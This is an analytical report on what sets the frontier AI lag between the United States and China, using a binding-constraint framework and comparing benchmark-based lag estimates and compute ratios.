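# Chips, money, electricity, researchers and regulation: what sets the AI gap between the United States and China

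## What it means for one factor to hold a country back

The United States and China develop most of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually reach a new level of capability first, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot follow after a lag of some months. Since 2022 the US government has tried to preserve this lag mainly through export controls, which require a licence to send advanced chips, chipmaking tools or related services to China.

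People disagree about what sets the lag. Many point to inputs, above all compute, the computing power developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users. Elly Rostoum, in an opinion piece for the think tank CEPA, calls compute "the binding constraint on frontier capability" and thinks it would be a mistake to prioritise debates about model outputs and voluntary safety commitments over securing enough of it. Kyle Chan told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital leave Chinese labs short of compute. Anthropic, which competes with those labs and so has a stake in the answer, thinks the United States largely needs to avoid helping China catch up. Others stress people. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* criticises a ban on one of Nvidia's chips and recommends retaining global talent and building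 up research instead.

Others worry about regulation. The Washington Examiner opinion article *A playbook for winning the tech race against China* warns that strict oversight bodies and limits on open-source models would undercut American leadership. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", but he thinks a single federal framework that overrides state law could help both consumers and industry.

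### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turn an input into a prediction of what should come next. Training means adjusting those numbers until the predictions are good. *The Weakest Link*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), divides training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns general knowledge from trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fine-tuning then uses millions of curated examples to make it follow instructions. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Running the trained model for users is called inference.

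Training and running a model both consist of arithmetic, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the right order of magnitude for Nvidia's current top products, ten thousand chips working together perfectly would finish in about 140 days and a hundred thousand in two weeks. Real runs take longer because chips don't work together perfectly. Experiments and inference compete for the same chips, so a developer with too few has to choose between serving today's customers and building the next model.

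The inputs are these:

- Chips. Frontier developers use specialised processors that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Nearly all of those behind frontier models come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and supply can jam at several points: the factories themselves, the fast memory that feeds each processor, and the packaging step that joins the two.
- Money, which pays for the other inputs, mostly long before a model earns anything.
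- Electricity, for computing and for cooling. American data centres are reaching gigawatt scale, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.
- Researchers and engineers. Some devise new methods, some write the software for running experiments quickly, and some keep tens of thousands of chips working as one machine.
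- Data. ARI thinks China has the edge here. In 2025 it counted at least 47 copyright lawsuits over training data against American companies and about five against Chinese ones. Many Chinese websites also shut out foreign visitors, while Chinese firms can collect text from American sites fairly freely. If so, a shortage of raw text does not explain China's lag. Private material such as company code is another matter, since it suits the later training stages and American firms have better access to it.
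- Permission to operate. A developer needs permits to build and to connect to the grid, and the legal right to release what it has trained. A disclosure rule makes it publish or report safety information but requires no approval before release. A release control is stronger, since it lets a government delay, restrict or withdraw a model.

### Binding constraints and shadow prices

Development economists faced a similar problem in asking why some poor countries stay poor. Such a country usually lacks many things, and its government cannot fix them all. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposed looking for the binding constraint, the one whose removal would do the most good. It used shadow prices to find that constraint. An input's shadow price is the gain from one more unit of it. An input can be scarce by ordinary standards and still have a shadow price of zero because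 something else limits growth first.

In an invented example, two countries each want to run as many chips as possible. Each row of the table gives the number of chips that one input would support if no other input were limited.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips its developers can obtain | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Chips their money would pay for | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Chips the power supply can run | 400,000 | 250,000 |
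| Chips the researchers can keep busy | 250,000 | 450,000 |
| Chips at work | 100,000 | 250,000 |

Doubling the money in Country A would not put any more chips to work, because its developers already have cash they cannot turn into chips. The shadow price of money is therefore zero. An extra chip, however, would be put to work. If a chip costs $50,000 and its work is worth $120,000 to the developer, permission to buy one more is worth $70,000, and a smuggler could charge up to that much on top of the list price. If chips became freely available, Country A would increase the number at work to 200,000, at which point money would be the limit.

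The example assumes that no input can substitute for another. ARI comes close to assuming this when it writes that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input". In practice, inputs can partly substitute for one another. Good researchers can get more out of each chip, and money can pay for chips rented in another country. Shadow prices therefore tend to fall gradually as an input becomes plentiful, and two constraints can bind at once.

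Hausmann and colleagues put the general case in one equation:

$$\frac{du}{d\tau_j} = -\lambda_j + \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{\partial(\mu^s_i - \mu^p_i)}{\partial \tau_j}$$

Here *u* is the welfare of the average person and *τⱼ* is the size of some obstacle *j*, such as a tax or a market that works badly. The multiplier *λⱼ*, or shadow price, is the direct gain from making that obstacle slightly smaller, and it is zero when the constraint does not bind. The sum covers the side effects of shrinking the obstacle, which changes the gaps between what other activities are worth to society (*μˢ*) and to the people who carry them out (*μᵖ*), and can widen them. Almost nobody can calculate these side effects in advance, so the three economists advise governments to target the obstacle with the largest *λ* and accept some uncertainty about the rest.

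That is different from targeting the largest *τ*. They point out that a country with a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may gain almost nothing by abolishing it if businesses see little worth investing in. The same caution applies to AI. A law that looks onerous may not delay a developer, while a seemingly minor delay at a grid operator can hold up a whole data centre. Because the framework treats government-made obstacles and ordinary shortages alike, it also gives both camps a common measure, which is the number of months a country would gain if a given obstacle or shortage were removed.

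### Four tests

Nobody can observe a shadow price directly. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned the idea into a working method, and *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) summarises the method's four tests.

The first test of whether an input is holding a country back is its price, which should be high. In 1998 Brazil's overnight interest rate was above 30% after inflation, a sign that savings were very scarce. El Salvador also saved little, but its lending rates were the lowest in a comparison of 16 Latin American countries, so savings were probably not what held it back. But official prices can be meaningless where a government caps, subsidises or rations something. Nvidia's list price is a poor guide to a chip's value in a country where selling it is illegal. The prices Chinese buyers pay on the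 grey market, or to rent chips, are a better guide.

Another way to test whether a factor is holding a country back is to see whether results change when the constraint loosens. When Salvadorans abroad sent home much more money, investment did not rise, and domestic saving fell by almost as much as remittances rose. For AI, one could look at what Chinese developers achieve after Washington tightens or relaxes limits on chip sales, or whether American releases slow down when a state law takes effect. These comparisons are messy because months pass between the delivery of a chip and the release of a model trained on it, and other things change in the meantime.

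People also spend effort and money to get round a binding constraint. Factory owners who buy diesel generators value reliable power at more than the official tariff. Chip smuggling would be evidence of this kind, as would remote access, which is the use of chips in a data centre abroad over the network. But a successful workaround also weakens the constraint. Large-scale smuggling would show both that Chinese developers badly want more chips and that they are less short of them than the rules were meant to make them.

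The last test is called "camels and hippos". A place with many camels and no hippos is probably short of water, because camels need little of it. If a shortage of compute is what holds China back, developers and products that need little compute should do well there. Brookings describes a Chinese industry that concentrates on efficient models and on getting AI into use. This fits, but the same pattern would appear if policymakers cared more about adoption. The test also applies to regulation. If disclosure rules seriously slowed American developers, developers not subject to the rules should be gaining on those who are.

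None of these signs is conclusive alone. *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?* (McCulloch and Zileviciute, 2017) reviewed 55 studies that used the method and found that over 40% identified electricity as a binding constraint. High electricity prices, however, did not reliably indicate which countries had this constraint. Tanzania's economy grew by more than 7% a year with only 24% of its people connected to power. The paper also cites earlier critics who complained that the method is so flexible that its results depend heavily on how the analyst applies it. That is a fair worry about the AI debate, where many of the people making the diagnosis have a policy to promote.

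### Two countries, two answers

The same shortage can hold back one country but not another. When Hausmann and colleagues compared Brazil and El Salvador, workers in both countries had similarly little schooling. Educated workers in Brazil earned an unusually large wage premium, which suggests that employers wanted more of them. In El Salvador the premium was below the regional average, and more schooling would mostly have lowered it further.

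According to CEPA, China cannot get enough advanced chips for AI, while the United States has the money and engineers but increasingly lacks the electricity to run the chips it buys, with waits of years for a grid connection. On this account, both countries are short of compute, but for unrelated reasons. Calling compute the binding constraint is therefore less informative than it sounds, because developers get compute by combining chips, power and money.

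The lag depends on both countries' constraints together. In the table, Country B leads by 2.5 to 1. If Country A gets another 50,000 chips, the lead shrinks to about 1.7 to 1. If Country B instead gets enough power to run another 50,000 chips, the lead grows to 3 to 1. More power for Country A would not change the lead. An American rule that delays every American model by a month would also cut the lag by up to a month if Chinese developers kept their pace, and by less if they depend on American models to learn from. So regulation can be slowing the United States even if chips explain why China is behind. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* takes roughly this view. It treats the contest as a matter of which country overcomes its own obstacles, and criticizes the United States for making little headway with its own.

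Which factor holds a country back also depends on the result in question. Brookings judges that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to artificial general intelligence, but China is also running several other races. The lag concerns only the best models, and a shortage that holds back the best Chinese model might do little to slow the spread of AI through Chinese factories.

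Constraints change over time, too. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis exposed its weak institutions. They had been weak all along, but this did more harm as the economy grew. The possibility of such changes is the best defence of ARI's advice that the United States should try to lead in every input. On a strict weakest-link view, improving any input other than the weakest has no effect today, but it may help once the weakest is fixed.

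### Why the inputs are hard to tell apart

Money buys chips, and chips attract researchers. ARI lists access to cutting-edge compute among the reasons researchers choose the United States. Better researchers make better models, which bring in revenue and investment to buy more chips. A country that is ahead on one input will therefore tend to be ahead on several, so comparing two countries cannot show which input caused the lead. Chan's diagnosis has this problem. If Chinese labs lack chips because of both export controls and a shortage of capital, lifting the controls would help only to the extent that the labs could afford more chips.

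Money is the hardest factor to rule out as the constraint, because a shortage of money looks like a shortage of whatever the money would have bought. *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, describes the difficulty of disproving a finance constraint as one of the thorniest findings from more than a decade of practice.

A shortage may also be a consequence of success. McCulloch and Zileviciute note that growth raises the demand for electricity, and American developers are short of power partly because they have obtained so many chips. A slow grid would hardly limit a country with few chips. Better evidence comes from cases where one input changed and the others did not, such as a chip ban that took effect overnight on companies with plenty of cash.

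## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates made in 2026 put the lag at anywhere from a few weeks to eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Some compare scores on a given day and give the gap in points or per cent. Others count how many months ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The gap in scores can shrink while the gap in months grows, or the reverse.

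### The narrowing of 2024

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) compared the best American and the best Chinese model on four benchmarks, or standardised tests, in its annual survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. The table gives the American lead in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
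| MMLU | General knowledge | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Expert-level questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Chinese models had clearly improved, but some of these tests had also become too easy to show how far apart the models were. Stanford HAI lists MMLU and HumanEval among the benchmarks that models have saturated, with top scores close to the maximum. The gap stayed widest on MMMU, where the best model of 2024 scored 78.2% and still had room to improve. Stanford HAI also assumes that the scores companies publish are accurate, although it mentions models that did worse when outsiders tested them.

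The narrowing became famous when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, which came out a few months earlier, R1 works through a problem step by step before it answers. DeepSeek reported using a fraction of the usual hardware, and many people began to doubt that export controls were working. Large American technology companies temporarily lost over a trillion dollars in market value, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

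### What an Arena score means

Both editions of the AI Index also use Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If model A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and model B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that a voter prefers A is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

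In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. For a 39-point difference, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10<sup>−0.0975</sup>), or about 0.56, so voters would prefer the American model in about 56 out of 100 comparisons, leaving ties aside.

Stanford HAI reports this lead as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage means very little, because the odds that voters prefer one model to another depend only on the difference between the two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would lower the percentage to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%, but neither would change those odds.

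The American lead shrank until early 2025 and then grew. In January 2024 it was 9.26%, which at the ratings of the time was a little over 100 points and a win rate of about 65%. For February 2025, the 2025 edition has 1,385 points against 1,362, a win rate of 53%. The 2026 edition revises that month to 1,405 against 1,400, a win rate close to 50%, because it uses ratings with "style control", which correct for voters' preference for certain lengths and layouts. On the revised ratings, the American lead grew from 5 points to 39 over the following year. Stanford HAI nevertheless concludes that the gap "has effectively closed", which is fair only as a description of how often voters can tell the difference.

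Developers can also tune their models to Arena. In an analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that companies may privately test several variants of a model. They also found that training on Arena-style conversations raises scores on tests derived from Arena. A high rating may therefore partly reflect tuning to the preferences of Arena's voters.

### From scores to months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the index includes harder tests as well as easy ones, it can still distinguish between models that score near the maximum on the easy ones.

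Epoch estimates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese score and finding when the leading American model last scored the same or worse, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

The ECI scores that Epoch AI published for 1 September 2026 allow a similar calculation for newer models. For each Chinese model, the table shows the first American model with a higher score and the time between the two releases. Every Chinese model in the table except DeepSeek V4 Pro was the country's best when it came out.

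| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First American model above it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 |
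| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |

R1's five-week lag understates how far it trailed American models. American scores rise in jumps, and R1's score fell between two successive highs, three points below o1's. No Chinese model came within a point of o1 until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, more than five months after o1's release. The five-week figure is also below the four-month minimum in Epoch's own estimate, which used an earlier version of the scores.

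These figures also measure the lag on release day, when it is shortest. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max, and American models had been ahead of its score for seven months. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. Commentators tend to write about the gap just after a big Chinese release, so they usually describe it when it is smallest.

The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put the lag between about three and seven months even if the American scores were exact. The calculation also uses release dates, but developers often have a model well before the public does. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and gave it to safety testers, but did not release it to the public until April 2025. Counting from the announcement would add almost four months to any lag behind o3.

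In a related estimate, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, from January 2026. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this is roughly a comparison between the two countries. The two averages are hard to reconcile, because American scores have risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months.

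### DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month estimate

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests Chinese models against American ones. After DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own reported results were level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only about two months old.

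CAISI used nine benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. The benchmarks with the widest gaps between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come first. GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller, cheaper American model.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (not public) | Software | 78 | 41 | 44 |
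| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | – | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 73 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 87 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 74 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 90 | 97 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 92 | 96 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 93 | 96 |

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held-out tests, whose tasks are not public and so are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language.

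To combine the results, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing. A pupil who gets 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. The theory handles this by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the pupils. If model *i* has ability *θᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty *δⱼ*, the chance of success is

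$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 has 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To get a lag in months, CAISI plots these scores against release dates. DeepSeek V4 scores close to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

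The formula assumes that a single ability explains performance on every task, which seems doubtful because DeepSeek V4 nearly ties with GPT-5.5 in mathematics but is far behind it in hacking. CAISI also gives its five domains equal weight, though hacking and abstract reasoning each rest on one test. As a result, the three tests with the widest gaps carry half the total weight, while the three mathematics contests carry a fifth. A different but equally defensible weighting would give a smaller gap. In addition, outsiders can't rerun PortBench, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

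Critics can also point out that CAISI has some political incentive to find a large gap. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees the agency, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

Still, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The ECI, which comes from outside government, also puts DeepSeek V4 just below GPT-5, a lag of 8.5 months. The agreement between the two is better evidence than either number alone.

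However, China's lag may be shorter than DeepSeek's eight months. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 four days before DeepSeek V4, and Kimi's ECI score was almost two points higher, which put it only five months behind the American frontier. The two models' error margins overlap, so it is not certain that Kimi is better. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but an untested one may have been better.

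### Why the gap depends on the test

DeepSeek V4 fits a pattern of Chinese models trailing American ones by more in some skills than in others. In CAISI's evaluation of September 2025, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost all of 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, it scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, against GPT-5's 89.8%, and was slightly ahead in one mathematics contest. But it solved 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

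Saturation accounts for much of this. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 14 times those of DeepSeek V4. On tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore lead by 43 percentage points. On easy tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves 96% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve 99.7%, a lead of under four points, even though the difference in ability is the same. Faulty questions make this worse by limiting how high any good model can score. Stanford HAI reports a review of nine benchmarks that found between 2% and 42% of the questions invalid.

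Contamination is another possible cause. A model can score well by recalling test questions and answers that were in its training data. One pair of software tests gives little reason to suspect DeepSeek V4 in particular. Its score drops from 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on the secret PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini's drops slightly further, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench is probably just harder. Training on the outputs of American models might also raise scores on familiar kinds of question more than on new ones.

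The gap looks smaller on Arena for a different reason. Voters write their own prompts, and both models may answer an ordinary request well, so voters choose by taste. Arena is a good measure for a company choosing a chatbot, but a poor guide to which model can find a flaw in a browser or complete a day's worth of programming.

Long tasks, by contrast, magnify small differences between models. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 98% of the time and another 95%, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. Over 32 steps, the first model succeeds 52% of the time and the second 19%. Real models can often notice a mistake and try again, so their success rates would be higher, but models that look equal in conversation can still differ greatly as agents.

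### From Kimi K3 to December 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 caused the biggest stir since R1. The model topped Arena's front-end coding ranking, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* said it had "all but erased" the American lead. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. Alibaba owns the *South China Morning Post*, which published Chow's article.

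A week after the release, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published the results of a joint hacking test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one part, models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

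The other part, ExploitBench, tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The two institutes call their findings preliminary because they ran few tests. CAISI had also found some of the widest gaps in hacking before, so these results can't represent Kimi K3's abilities in general, but they make a lag of only weeks hard to believe.

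Press reports in October put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) attributes this figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, which had reported about 15% early in the year and 9% in May. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports the 6% figure for June from the same series. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China was two to three months behind.

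The 3% gap between the top Chinese and American models comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) reported in *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. DeepSeek's model therefore lost 14% more points than Anthropic's. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The narrowing from 15% is still substantial, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain it because LiveBench's makers regularly add new questions.

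By December, however, an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, showed the gap widening. This index also combines several benchmarks into one score. According to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, no Chinese model was in the index's top ten on 8 December. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47. The gap had been four points in January, but the two figures are not comparable because Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to non-public questions and complex agent tasks. The more recent increase, from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, is clearer. The best American score rose by seven points in that time and the best Chinese score by one.

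Chinese models were losing their price advantage on this index as well. GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. In April, CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

The measures disagree about the direction partly because they cover different periods.

| Measure | American lead | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index benchmarks | 13.5–31.6 points at the end of 2023, 0.3–8.1 a year later | Narrowed |
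| Arena win rate | About 65% in January 2024, 51% in February 2025, 56% in March 2026 | Narrowed, then widened |
| ECI lag at release | 13.8 months in May 2024, 6.7 in November 2025, 4.4 in July 2026 | Narrowed, unevenly |
| CAISI trend | Roughly eight months as of April 2026 | Held |
| LiveBench | About 15% early in 2026, 3% in September | Narrowed |
| Artificial Analysis | 12 points in autumn 2026, 18 in December | Widened |

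In November, the American model Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is almost 17 points above Kimi K3, which had the highest Chinese score on 1 September. The lag had grown to about eight months by November if no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3, but it was shorter if a newer model, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had done so.

The best Chinese score rose by nine points between Kimi K2.5 in January and Kimi K3 in July. If that pace continued, a Chinese model would match Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in about May 2027, six months after that model's release. At 14 points a year, the average American pace since late 2024, a Chinese model would match it in September 2027, a lag of more than ten months.

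## How much computing power each side has, and what the difference is worth in months

A leading American developer has about ten times as much compute as a leading Chinese one. If capability depended on compute alone, this gap would put Chinese models 10 to 17 months behind, or more at recent growth rates. The measured lag is mostly between five and eight months. Compute could therefore account for the whole lag, and it is harder to explain why the lag isn't longer.

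### The compute ratio

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the five leading American developers have an average of 1.37 million B300-equivalents each, compared with 130,000 for the five leading Chinese developers. A B300 is one of Nvidia's top chips, used here as a unit for adding up chips of different speeds. The compute ratio, American compute divided by Chinese compute, is thus about 10, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18.

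The American figure is consistent with other estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from OpenAI's statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. It converts this to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, based on which chips Nvidia had been selling and how much power each one draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gave 1.64 million. One B300 matches about two and a half H100s, so OpenAI had roughly 690,000 B300-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI then committed to tripling its compute budget in 2026. Chinese developers disclose less. Moonshot published neither the number nor the type of chips behind Kimi K3, so the Chinese half of the ratio is probably less reliable.

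For whole countries, Pilz and Khan put the ratio of American to Chinese computing power at about 11 by location, 8 by user and 6 by memory bandwidth. The count by location compares the chips inside each country, while the count by user credits Chinese companies with the chips they rent in data centres abroad. If the American total stayed the same, rented chips equal to three-eighths of those inside China would lower the ratio from 11 to 8.

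Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data between its memory and its processors. It often limits inference, because a model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer. The Nvidia H200, which Washington has licensed for export to China, has about 40% of a B300's processing speed but 60% of its memory bandwidth. A country that relies on such chips therefore looks less far behind in bandwidth than in processing speed. This distinction matters more as the use of AI agents grows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

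Other estimates of the national ratio are similar. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, uses 9 to 1, and Dan Wang's essay for Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, gives about 7 to 1. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares chips installed in the United States with all those Chinese companies can reach, at home or abroad. It puts the 2027 ratio at 6 or 7 to 1 under looser policies and 12 to 1 if Washington closes off smuggling, remote access and H200 sales. By 2030 the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 1 to 17 to 1, depending on American policy and on how many chips China can make.

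Much larger ratios usually cover only new chips. IFP earlier estimated an American advantage of 21 to 49 times in compute produced in 2026, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. The top of that range counts the 4-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's newer chips, which is faster but less precise than the usual 8-bit kind. With unrestricted H200 sales, the estimated advantage fell to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Developers are training models on chips they already have, so a ratio for one year's production is weak evidence about those models.

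### Training, experiments and serving users

A developer divides its chips among inference, experiments and the final training run, which produces the model it releases. Experiments include running small trials, testing new methods, generating synthetic training data and training full models that are never released.

The final training run takes only a small share of a developer's spending on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI's spending in 2024 with that of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For the Chinese companies, the paper uses the published research budgets and estimates the cost of each released model from its training FLOP, chip speed and rental prices.

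| Developer | Compute for research and development | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs and 41 times as much on everything else. It spent about 18 times as much as Z.ai on final training runs and 24 times as much on everything else. The periods compared differ by up to nine months and the estimates have wide margins of error, but the Chinese companies seem to be further behind in spending on experiments than on final training runs.

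A developer that follows others can skip some experiments because it already knows what worked. Denain and Wu point out that this should leave more of its budget for final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and even MiniMax's share for final runs drops to about 12% without its video models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that copying has not removed the need for expensive experiments, and that developers with plenty of compute can copy from the others too.

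Parrack assumes that a 3.5-fold compute advantage makes research only about 1.9 times faster, because researchers need the results of one experiment to design the next and so cannot run them all at once. This is close to a square-root rule, under which ten times the compute would speed up research a little more than threefold.

Serving users takes a growing share of computing power. OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The rest of the bill, most of which presumably went on serving users, grew from about $2 billion to $7 billion.

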